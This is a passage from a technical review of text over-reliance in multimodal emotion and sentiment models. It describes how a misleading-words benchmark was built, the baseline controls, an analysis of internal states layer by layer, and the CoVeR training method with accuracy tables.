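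The initial pool of 2,040 candidates included ordinary clips as a check on the annotators. Some candidates came from the single-input ratings, and others came from MUStARD++, the collection of sarcastic speech in *A Multimodal Corpus for Emotion Recognition in Sarcasm* (2022), which labels both the emotion a speaker displays and the underlying emotion.

Four text-only language models then classified the sentiment of each transcript. A clip with supposedly misleading words was kept only if at least three of the four got the sentiment wrong, and a clip with misleading expressions only if at least three got it right. An earlier version used LLM-Fusion itself as the filter, but a text-only model with 7 billion parameters got the sentiment right on 45% of that version's English candidates.

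Finally, three annotators judged the sentiment of each remaining clip from the transcript, then from the muted video, then from the full clip. A misleading-words clip was kept only if most annotators chose the wrong sentiment from the transcript and the right one from the full clip. They also had to name the voice, the face or a mixture of cues as decisive.

Wang and colleagues then tested several multimodal language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, without further training. The best solved 32.7% of the misleading-words clips. Three vision-language models solved 61 to 69% from the muted video but only 13 to 22% when they also had the transcript. The video and questions were the same in both conditions, so the transcript caused the drop. The size of the drop reflects the filter, though, which kept only transcripts that fool language models.

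### Two controls that ignore the speaker

The filter also makes it possible to score well on the misleading-words clips by reversing a text-only model's answers. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four text-only models, answered 5.5% of these clips correctly, and reversing its answers raised that to 94.4%. The same reversal gave correct answers for 0.7% of the clips with misleading expressions. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that a high score on misleading words does not prove that a system uses the voice or face.

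The reversed reader is a different model from the ones it is meant to check. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) warns against such comparisons because it found that changing the text model could reverse the apparent effect of conflicting cues. The difference matters here because LLM-Fusion classified 44.0% of the misleading-words clips correctly from text alone, so reversing its own text-only answers would give about 56%.

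A second control labels every clip "negative". It scores 61.9% on misleading words and 83.6% on misleading expressions, because most of the clips are negative. This makes LLM-Fusion's score of 58.8% very hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy on each collection, so each copy could learn how common negative clips were in that collection.

The four largest sources of misleading-words clips differ greatly in this respect. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

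| Source | Clips | Always "negative" | LLM-Fusion, text alone | Voice and face | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 281 | 51 | 56 | 82 | 75 |
| MELD | 176 | 79 | 35 | 77 | 46 |
| MUStARD++ | 53 | 100 | 83 | 99 | 88 |
| CH-SIMSv2 | 49 | 35 | 12 | 81 | 43 |

On MELD, which consists of scenes from the television series *Friends*, voice and face alone do no better than always giving the same answer. The 31-point fall in accuracy after adding text may partly mean that the model stopped giving a default answer that happened to be right. CH-SIMSv2 provides much stronger evidence that the words mislead the model. Voice and face alone reach 81% accuracy there, compared with 35% for a constant answer, and adding the words lowers accuracy to 43%.

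### Where the words take over

To look inside LLM-Fusion, Wang and colleagues ran each clip with all inputs, with one input and with no content at all. They compared the internal states of the four collecting tokens at every layer using

reliance on text = cos(h_all − h_none, h_text − h_none)

Each h is the average state of those tokens. Subtracting h_none removes the part due to the prompt, which would otherwise make all the states look nearly identical. A value near 1 means the full clip moves the state in nearly the same direction as the text alone.

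This value averaged 0.49 to 0.63 in the first two-thirds of the layers and 0.68 to 0.81 in the last third, while the corresponding value for the face fell. It was generally as high on conflict cases as on clips where the inputs agreed. Li and colleagues had also found a late shift towards text in vision-language models. But two states can point in the same direction without one causing the other, and Wang and colleagues state that the measure is not causal.

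Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, tested causes of text dominance by intervening in Qwen2-Audio-7B. They gave the model recordings with false text claims, for example that a female speaker was male. A simple classifier identified the speaker's gender perfectly from the features entering the language model, so the information had not been lost by that point.

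When the model answered in its own words, Banerjee and colleagues blocked attention from the generated tokens to the claim in layers 10 to 21. The share of answers that followed the claim fell from 100% to 38%. In multiple-choice questions, blocking only the direct link from the answer to the claim left the share at 98%, because the claim had already influenced the tokens in between.

### CoVeR: single-input judges and a withheld loss

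Counterfactual-View Reliability learning (CoVeR) is Wang and colleagues' training method for LLM-Fusion. For every clip, it runs the same network on all the available inputs together and on each one alone. The single-input predictions serve as judges, each with its own loss, as in BalGrad and UniMod. Those methods train every input to predict the overall label, but CoVeR trains each judge to predict what its input conveys by itself. For a sarcastic compliment, the text judge's prediction should therefore be positive even if the clip's overall label is negative.

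The judges' scores then determine whether the clip is used to train the joint prediction. Scores run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. The voice or face counts as disagreeing if its score is on the opposite side of neutral from the text judge's and at least τ/2 from neutral, which is 0.2 when τ is 0.4.

Suppose a sarcastic clip has a true score of 0.2. The text judge gives 0.8, the face judge 0.25 and the voice judge 0.45, while the joint prediction is 0.7. The face score conflicts with the text score, but the voice score is too close to neutral to count. Ordinary training would use the squared error of the joint prediction, (0.7 − 0.2)² = 0.25, whose slope of 2 × 0.5 = 1 pushes the prediction down. CoVeR instead uses the face judge's 0.25 in the loss and treats it as a constant, so the slope for the joint prediction is zero. If the voice and face scores both conflict with the text score,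 the program uses their average.

This choice is surprising because it withholds the main loss on clips where the words mislead, and Deng and colleagues added examples of that kind to reduce text bias. Wang and colleagues argue that the text judge and the joint prediction share weights, so conflicting targets can pull them in opposite directions. They also tried counting conflict cases five times as heavily. Accuracy on those cases rose from 21.7 to 24.4% on CMU-MOSI but fell from 58.6 to 52.3% on CH-SIMSv2.

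Withholding may also help because the rule applies to clips where the words are right and the voice or face misleads, and training on these clips encourages the system to trust text. CMU-MOSI's training set has 297 of them and 55 with misleading words, so the rule may remove more training that favours the words than training that counts against them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two kinds of clip are about equally common in CH-SIMS (99 and 105), where the rule also helped. On conflict cases in CH-SIMS, the judges' losses alone gave 41.3%, and withholding raised this to 47.7%, or about two more clips out of 31.

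CoVeR needs each input in every training clip to be rated on its own, and each pass through the data takes 5.7 times as long. The designer must also know which input dominates, and it is not always the text. Han, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* that several emotion models relied too much on sound when it conflicted with the picture.

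### How much CoVeR changed

At test time, CoVeR's accuracy mode uses only the joint prediction and runs as fast as LLM-Fusion. Robust mode also runs the judges, which makes the delay six times as long, and can replace the joint answer with a prediction from the voice or face that disagrees with it. The same override works on LLM-Fusion without retraining. The table shows accuracy in per cent on clips where the inputs agree and clips where they conflict.

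| System | CMU-MOSI, agree | CMU-MOSI, conflict | CH-SIMSv2, agree | CH-SIMSv2, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Fusion | 94.1 | 21.7 | 93.7 | 58.6 |
| LLM-Fusion with override | 92.5 | 33.9 | 86.8 | 72.3 |
| CoVeR, accuracy mode | 95.2 | 28.3 | 93.7 | 59.5 |
| CoVeR, robust mode | 95.3 | 31.1 | 87.6 | 69.9 |

In accuracy mode, the gain on conflict cases is two or three clips on CMU-MOSI and less than one on CH-SIMSv2. The override solved more conflict cases with LLM-Fusion's untrained judges than with CoVeR's trained ones, but with the untrained judges it also caused more errors where the inputs agreed.

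The most favourable result is on IEMOCAP, with a rise from 54.0% to 67.4% on 87 conflict cases. However, the single-input networks used to select those cases also supplied the training targets for CoVeR's judges, which may give CoVeR an advantage on this test.

The table below gives accuracy on MR-Bench-H. MMIN is an older method that reconstructs missing inputs. The steering row adapts an idea from *EmoMM* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which detects conflicts at test time and redirects the model's attention. Wang and colleagues instead shift LLM-Fusion's internal states away from those produced by text alone.

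| System | Misleading words (%) | Misleading expressions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only model, answers reversed | 94.4 | 0.7 |
| Always "negative" | 61.9 | 83.6 |
| LLM-Fusion | 58.8 | 93.1 |
| MMIN | 60.7 | 91.9 |
| LLM-Fusion with steering | 61.2 | 91.2 |
| CoVeR, accuracy mode | 61.7 | 93.6 |
| CoVeR, robust mode | 63.0 | 84.8 |

On clips where the words mislead, CoVeR's accuracy mode scored 2.9 points higher than LLM-Fusion, which is about 18 more clips correct. The gain is uncertain because CoVeR's score had a standard deviation of 2.8 points over three training runs, and the score is still no higher than always giving the same answer would achieve. Unlike steering, CoVeR did not lose accuracy on misleading expressions.

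Wang and colleagues measure text over-reliance most directly by taking the clips with misleading words that a system gets right from voice and face alone and calculating the share it gets wrong when text is added. This share was 32.2% for LLM-Fusion and 30.1% for CoVeR. LLM-Fusion got roughly 490 clips right without text, so the difference corresponds to about ten clips.

Compared with accuracy mode, robust mode got about eight more of the 620 clips with misleading words right, but about 25 fewer of the 280 with misleading expressions. By the break-even formula used earlier for false descriptions, switching to robust mode improves overall accuracy on clips with either problem only if words are the misleading input in more than 87% of them. That threshold is rough because the two sets come largely from different collections, and so were largely tested on different trained copies of the system.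 But there is a similar trade-off within a single dataset, CH-SIMSv2, where robust mode gained 10.4 points on conflict cases and lost 6.1 on the far more common clips where words, voice and face agreed.
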